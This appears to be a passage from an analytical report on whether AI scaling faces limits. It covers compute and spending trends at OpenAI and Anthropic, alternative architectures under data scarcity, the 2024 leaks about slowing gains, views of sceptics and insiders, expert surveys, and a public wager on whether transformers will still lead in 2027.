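The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply of AI compute has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the working stock at the end of that year. If both rates continued, they would use about 80 percent within five years, and their computing power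 could then hardly grow faster than chip production. Competition from Google, Meta and xAI would make this happen sooner.

The compute shortage is already affecting buyers, with the price of renting a chip rising about 30 percent in early 2026. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but even that wouldn't meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

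Electricity use is growing almost as fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Most of the growth in computing capacity therefore comes from added power, and the rest from more computation per watt. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, after tripling its capacity in each of the two previous years. If it kept tripling, it would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI forecasts a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, which already implies slower growth.

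### Spending and revenue

Developers seldom publish the cost of their largest training runs, but the figures for OpenAI allow a rough estimate. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and had the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips on average that year, so each chip cost about $15,000 a year. Josh You estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about 250,000 chips for three months. At that rate, the run would have cost a little under $1 billion, excluding staff, experiments and failed runs.

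Total spending on compute is much larger, because it also covers research and serving customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

So far, revenue has kept up with spending on compute. In a November 2026 filing, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. Four quarters at 47 percent would still multiply revenue by 4.7, a little more than the yearly growth in compute spending. At 30 percent a quarter, revenue would grow less than threefold a year, more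 slowly than costs.

The same filing included an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to computing power that Anthropic rented on short contracts. A company that rents $5 billion of compute at short notice has too few chips to serve its customers, so the loss is weak evidence that models have become too expensive to sell. The long contracts are a greater risk. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and will have to keep growing quickly to pay for it.

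OpenAI's margin looks thinner. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier, while the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Investors are still willing to cover the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Most of the lenders have some protection from Broadcom or Google, which profit from the chips involved. Lenders with Broadcom's support accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of the chip loan, while those without it, who are also repaid later, wanted 8.5 percent. The suppliers' support makes borrowing cheaper but concentrates the risk, because if AI revenue fell short, they could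 lose sales and have to cover their customers' debts at the same time. The big cloud companies also have less spare cash than before. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected their investment to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

### A thousandfold increase in five years

If spending on compute grows fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes log(1,000)/log(4), or 4.98 years. The table starts from Anthropic's annualized spending in late 2026.

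| Year | Annual spending on compute |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 billion |
| 2027 | $160 billion |
| 2028 | $640 billion |
| 2029 | $2.6 trillion |
| 2030 | $10 trillion |
| 2031 | $41 trillion |

Epoch AI expects all companies' combined investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Anthropic alone would pass that rate in early 2029, and in 2031 it would spend more than a third of what the world now produces. Chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a thousandfold increase in computing power would take about a 270-fold increase in spending, but that would still mean spending $11 trillion in the final year.

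Epoch AI likewise argues that the leading developers can't keep up fourfold annual growth beyond the next few years unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029, because developers could go on training new models with the compute they have, and chips would keep improving. But the next hundredfold increase in compute, the size of a traditional GPT generation, would take longer. It takes 3.3 years at fourfold annual growth, 5 years at 2.5-fold growth, and almost 18 years if spending stays flat and only the chips improve.

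### Better designs when inputs are scarce

A slowdown in compute growth would make a better architecture more valuable. Suppose a new design has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it can get the same gain by waiting six months, and a cautious developer might prefer to wait. At 2.5-fold growth the wait would be nine months, and with flat spending it would be more than two and a half years. Savings such as the efficient attention in recent Chinese models would then matter more.

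A shortage of text can change which design is best. Chen and colleagues tested looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times and so do more computation without storing more parameters. On fresh text, looped models needed 6 to 16 percent more compute than conventional ones to reach the same loss. But when the researchers trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens, adding loops matched the best loss of a larger, carefully tuned conventional model while using 2.2 times less compute. They suspect that overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores, not on how often it uses them.

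*Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less impressive result with 100 million words of training text. A model that ran its 12 layers four times scored 76.2 percent on a grammar test, while a conventional 48-layer model, which needs the same compute to run, scored 70.8. But an ordinary 12-layer model scored 75.2 with about a quarter of the compute, and the looped model's one-point lead could be chance. Looping mostly avoided the harm that extra parameters do when training text is scarce. The researchers used ordinary weight decay, and a stronger setting might have helped the 48-layer model.

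The dispute over diffusion language models is another reason for caution. These models learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of always predicting the next one. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained one with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code, repeated up to about 150 times. It overtook a conventional model trained under matched conditions. But *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the advantage mainly to the random hiding of tokens during training. Conventional models did as well or better when trained with similar random disturbances and suitable weight decay.

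A developer who is running out of text should improve the training method first, since Kim and colleagues got their large savings without changing the transformer. The developer should then compare architectures on repeated text, tuning weight decay separately for each, because a ranking based on fresh text may no longer hold.

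## Insider reports, expert surveys and wagers

People at the leading laboratories know things that outsiders can't measure, such as whether a large training run reached its predicted loss. They usually also have money or a reputation at stake. Their statements are most useful when they are specific enough to check later, or when they go against the speaker's interest.

### The reports of November 2024

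The talk of a wall in late 2024 started largely with Palazzolo's story in the technology news site The Information, *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*. It was about Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it didn't consistently beat GPT-4 at programming. Employees who tested Orion found that it had reached GPT-4's level after 20 percent of its training, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024).

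Bloomberg followed within days with a report on three companies, which TechCentral reprinted as *Trouble ahead?* (2024). OpenAI had finished a first round of training Orion in September, and two people familiar with the matter said that the model had missed the company's desired performance. NDTV's reprint, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, cites three people who said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and two who blamed Orion's weak programming partly on a shortage of code to train on. Bloomberg also reported that the release date of Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, had slipped.

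All the sources were anonymous, and neither story reported a model's loss or the loss that a scaling law had predicted for it. A model can miss its "desired performance" because its loss departed from the scaling law, because the training went badly, or because managers hoped for too much. The stories are therefore evidence of disappointment, but they can't establish that loss has stopped falling as predicted. Most of the dozens of articles that appeared that month, including those in The Decoder and Dataconomy, retold one of the two investigations.

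By the Chinchilla formula, for a model of fixed size, going from 20 to 100 percent of the text cuts the loss from limited data by 36 percent with the original exponent and 45 percent with the refitted one. The final reduction in the learning rate should lower the loss further. These estimates suggest that Dataconomy was wrong to take the 20 percent figure to mean that the remaining training would add little. The figure is compatible with a finished Orion that was clearly better than GPT-4 but not as good as OpenAI had hoped.

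The comparison with the previous generation has a similar problem. OpenAI used about a hundred times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is half of a hundredfold one, so even with steady returns one would expect GPT-4.5 to improve on GPT-4 by only about half as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.

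### The denials, and what happened next

Sam Altman replied on X in mid-November 2024, "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more careful on Lex Fridman's podcast the same week. He said that scaling laws were empirical regularities, not laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain. He also said a shortage of data could stop progress. According to the Marketing AI Institute, people at OpenAI strongly disputed the idea of a slowdown. In December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also rejected the idea of a wall but expected progress to get harder because the easy gains had been made.

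A chief executive's short denial that scaling has hit a wall is weak evidence, because he would probably issue it either way. To use invented numbers, if he would deny a wall 95 percent of the time when there was none and 80 percent of the time when there was one, his denial should raise a reader's confidence that there is no wall from 50 percent to only 54 percent. Employees take a risk when they leak bad news, so a leak is stronger evidence. If leaks are three times as likely when a large run has disappointed, one leak should raise the reader's confidence that it has from 50 to 75 percent. Leakers can have grudges, but the difference in weight is realistic. Amodei's and Pichai's answers are more informative than Altman's because they conceded something.

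Two years later, the reports look accurate about the models they described, but wrong that progress across the field was stalling. Altman confirmed in February 2025 that Orion was GPT-4.5, and its release disappointed many people, as the leaks had suggested it would. Bloomberg had questioned whether modest improvements would justify the cost, and price did become a problem. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service within five months. But the much better models of 2025 and 2026 contradict The Decoder's conclusion that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling".

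Claude 3.5 Opus never came out, and it's still unclear why. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis claimed the model had turned out well and that Anthropic was using it privately to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei wrote a month later that Anthropic had not used any larger or more expensive model to train 3.5 Sonnet. If he is right, a detailed and confident account from well-connected outsiders was false, which is a reason for caution about the other leaks from that winter, including those that later events seem to support.

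### Sceptics with different complaints

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He pointed out that scaling laws were observations that might not last, and that they measured how well models predicted words, not how well they understood them. He was predicting what this report calls a usefulness wall, since he thought neural networks would stay unreliable unless researchers combined them with explicit symbols and rules, as in older AI.

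The essay's forecast of what larger networks could do has held up badly, but Marcus didn't withdraw it. In November 2024 he took the reports about Orion as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns, and in August 2025 he called GPT-5 overhyped and underwhelming. He has also argued that recent systems prove him right because they write and run programs, which is a way of working with symbols. He is partly right, since tools do make models more reliable. But developers added the tools to large transformers, and the larger models use them better. His prediction is hard to test because he counts both the models' failures and their successes with tools as evidence for it.

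Marcus has made at least one testable prediction. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI systems would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours and writing long programs without bugs. The bet will settle a disagreement about usefulness but not one about scale, because the systems may do the tasks by any method. Marcus has no large company to protect, but he has built much of his public reputation on his criticism of scaling.

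Ilya Sutskever's scepticism is harder to dismiss, because he was one of the main advocates of scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist. He told Reuters in November 2024 that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, he said that pretraining as we know it would end because "we have but one internet". In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

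Sutskever's main reason is that compute kept growing while the stock of text did not. He didn't publish a loss curve to support his claim that gains had "plateaued", and he had left OpenAI six months before he made it. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded in 2024 that has far less compute than OpenAI or Google. His company has a chance against them if ideas matter more than compute, so he has an interest in that being true, although he may equally have founded the company because he already believed it.

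Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that training compute is an unreliable guide to performance, since smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. Her claim is about the value of size compared with other improvements, so it would stand even if loss kept falling exactly as scaling laws predict. Hooker formerly led the research laboratory of Cohere, a developer of language models, and in 2025 she co-founded Adaption Labs, which is betting on models that adapt efficiently after training. Like Sutskever, she would gain if investors stopped equating quality with the size of the training run.

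### Insiders who say that returns continue

In February 2025, in the essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This is more useful than his denial because he states what he expects, which amounts to diminishing returns. He argues that the spending is still worthwhile because the economic value of each further step grows faster than its price. He and the sceptics therefore agree that returns diminish but disagree about how much the later gains are worth.

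Google's Oriol Vinyals went further when Gemini 3 came out in November 2025. He credited the model's improvement to better pretraining as well as better post-training, called the gain over Gemini 2.5 as large as any the team had seen, and said there were "no walls in sight". Vinyals had good access to the facts, but he was also announcing his employer's product. The model's scores support his claim about the size of the gain, but they don't show that it came from scale.

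Altman and Amodei need investors to pay for data centers years before any revenue arrives, so publicly admitting poor returns would be very expensive for them. Their companies' spending is somewhat better evidence than their words, because a developer that privately knew its large runs had failed would be foolish to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to more compute. But much of that compute serves customers or goes into reinforcement learning, and companies can overspend out of fear of a rival. The commitments show that the people with the best data still expect compute to be valuable, though not necessarily for pretraining.

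### What the surveys asked

In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by a panel on the future of AI research. The panel surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76 percent said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

The survey question was about whether scaling up current approaches would lead to general intelligence, but commentators have often cited the result as expert agreement that scaling has stopped working. A researcher could expect every scaling law to hold for another ten years and still answer "very unlikely", for example because they think general intelligence needs a body or a lasting memory. Someone else could think that gains have nearly stopped but that current models are already close enough. The phrase "current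 approaches" was also ambiguous. Reasoning models were a few months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning counted as scaling up or as a new approach. The survey is good evidence that most of the researchers who answered doubted this route to general intelligence, but it provides almost no information about whether the next model will be better than the last.

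Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, addresses the question more directly. The third panel published its report on November 10, 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists twelve takeaways. According to the first, scaling drove the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier toward reasoning and the compute used when a model answers.

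The headline of Constantin (2026), in the *Stanford AI100 report*, was that scaling "is running out of road". Constantin gives more limited reasons: developers are short of new, high-quality data, and compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Because both reasons concern the supply or cost of inputs, the panel's position is compatible with transformers still improving as scaling laws predict if developers could get enough data and compute.

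The evidence on inputs partly supports the panel. Public text may run short around 2028, and spending can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. But OpenAI and Anthropic were still increasing their computing power severalfold a year, so in 2026 the main limit on compute was its price. The shift toward reasoning only weakly supports the claim, since developers would have shifted anyway while reinforcement learning was cheap.

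The panel also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its benefits don't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. This bears directly on whether scaling faces a cost wall. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in revenue over a year is evidence against one, but it shows only that customers are willing to pay, not whether they earn the money back.

The AI100 project has a mixed record of forecasting scaling, and the panel openly acknowledges this. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), which announced a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, said the talk would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The new panel's last takeaway is that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. The panel's description of today's shortages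 therefore deserves more weight than its expectations about what will replace scaling. Its twelve members are also not a random sample of experts. They include Hooker and Peter Norvig, who spent many years at Google.

### The transformer's own inventors disagree

Llion Jones and Łukasz Kaiser, who both co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, have drawn different conclusions about architecture. Jones, now at Sakana AI, thinks the field explores too little, and VentureBeat described him in an October 2025 headline as "sick" of transformers. Kaiser, who went to OpenAI, told the *MAD Podcast* a month later that progress had not slowed, largely because reasoning models were at an early stage and improving rapidly. Each man's view suits his employer, since Sakana looks for alternatives and OpenAI sells very large models.

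Jones is talking about how the field should divide its research effort, and Kaiser about whether the present method still produces gains. Both can be right if a better design exists that nobody has looked for hard enough. A third co-author, Aidan Gomez, said at an Nvidia conference in 2024 that the world needed something better than the transformer. His company, Cohere, sells language models built on the transformer, so he was speaking against his immediate interest.

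### A bet on January 1, 2027

Two researchers turned the question about architecture into a public wager several years ago. Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of MosaicML, a company that helped customers train models, bet that the transformer would still lead. Sasha Rush of Cornell University, who has worked on state space models, took the other side. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition:

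- Date: January 1, 2027.
- Claim: "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position".
- Scope: most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing.

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, so its prices are rough estimates of probability. Its market on this wager stood at 56 percent for Frankle's side in August 2025, according to an earlier copy of the page, and at 64 percent in April 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus were more confident. In 2024, the users will_aldred and elifland asked there whether transformers would still lead most language benchmarks on the wager's deadline. The forecast was 72 percent in October 2024, with 13 forecasters, and 90 percent in 2025, with 16. These are small groups, and none of the figures is from the last months before the deadline.

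Much of the gap between 64 and 90 percent on nearly the same claim probably comes from uncertainty about what "Transformer-like" means. The gap is too large to come only from different views about technology. One trader on Manifold asked whether mixtures of experts would count. Another, who had talked to Rush, replied that Rush thought they would as long as the experts were transformers. Someone also asked about hybrids such as Jamba, a 2024 model from the Israeli company AI21 with one attention layer for every seven state space layers. The page records no ruling on hybrids.

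The wager's result can depend on how hybrid models are classified. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers (about 26 percent) use full attention, so a judge who required a majority of full-attention layers would exclude it. It would qualify under the rule of a separate Manifold market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which requires that attention, including linear attention, perform most of the mixing of information between tokens. By that rule, all of K3's layers are attention layers. Jamba would fail if one counted layers, although its state space layers do nearly the same thing mathematically as linear attention. The word "like" in the wager favors a generous reading, under which Frankle is very likely to win.

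The outcome is also hard to verify, because the models with the highest scores in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which don't publish their architectures. Response times suggest that several GPT models use a lot of full attention, but they reveal much less about Claude. A judge would have to presume that these models are transformers because nobody has announced otherwise.

A win for Frankle would also be weaker evidence for the transformer than it seems. One trader who had bet against him sold the position after concluding that researchers would mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If that happened, the transformer would have kept its lead partly because few people with enough compute tried to beat it, which is Jones's complaint.
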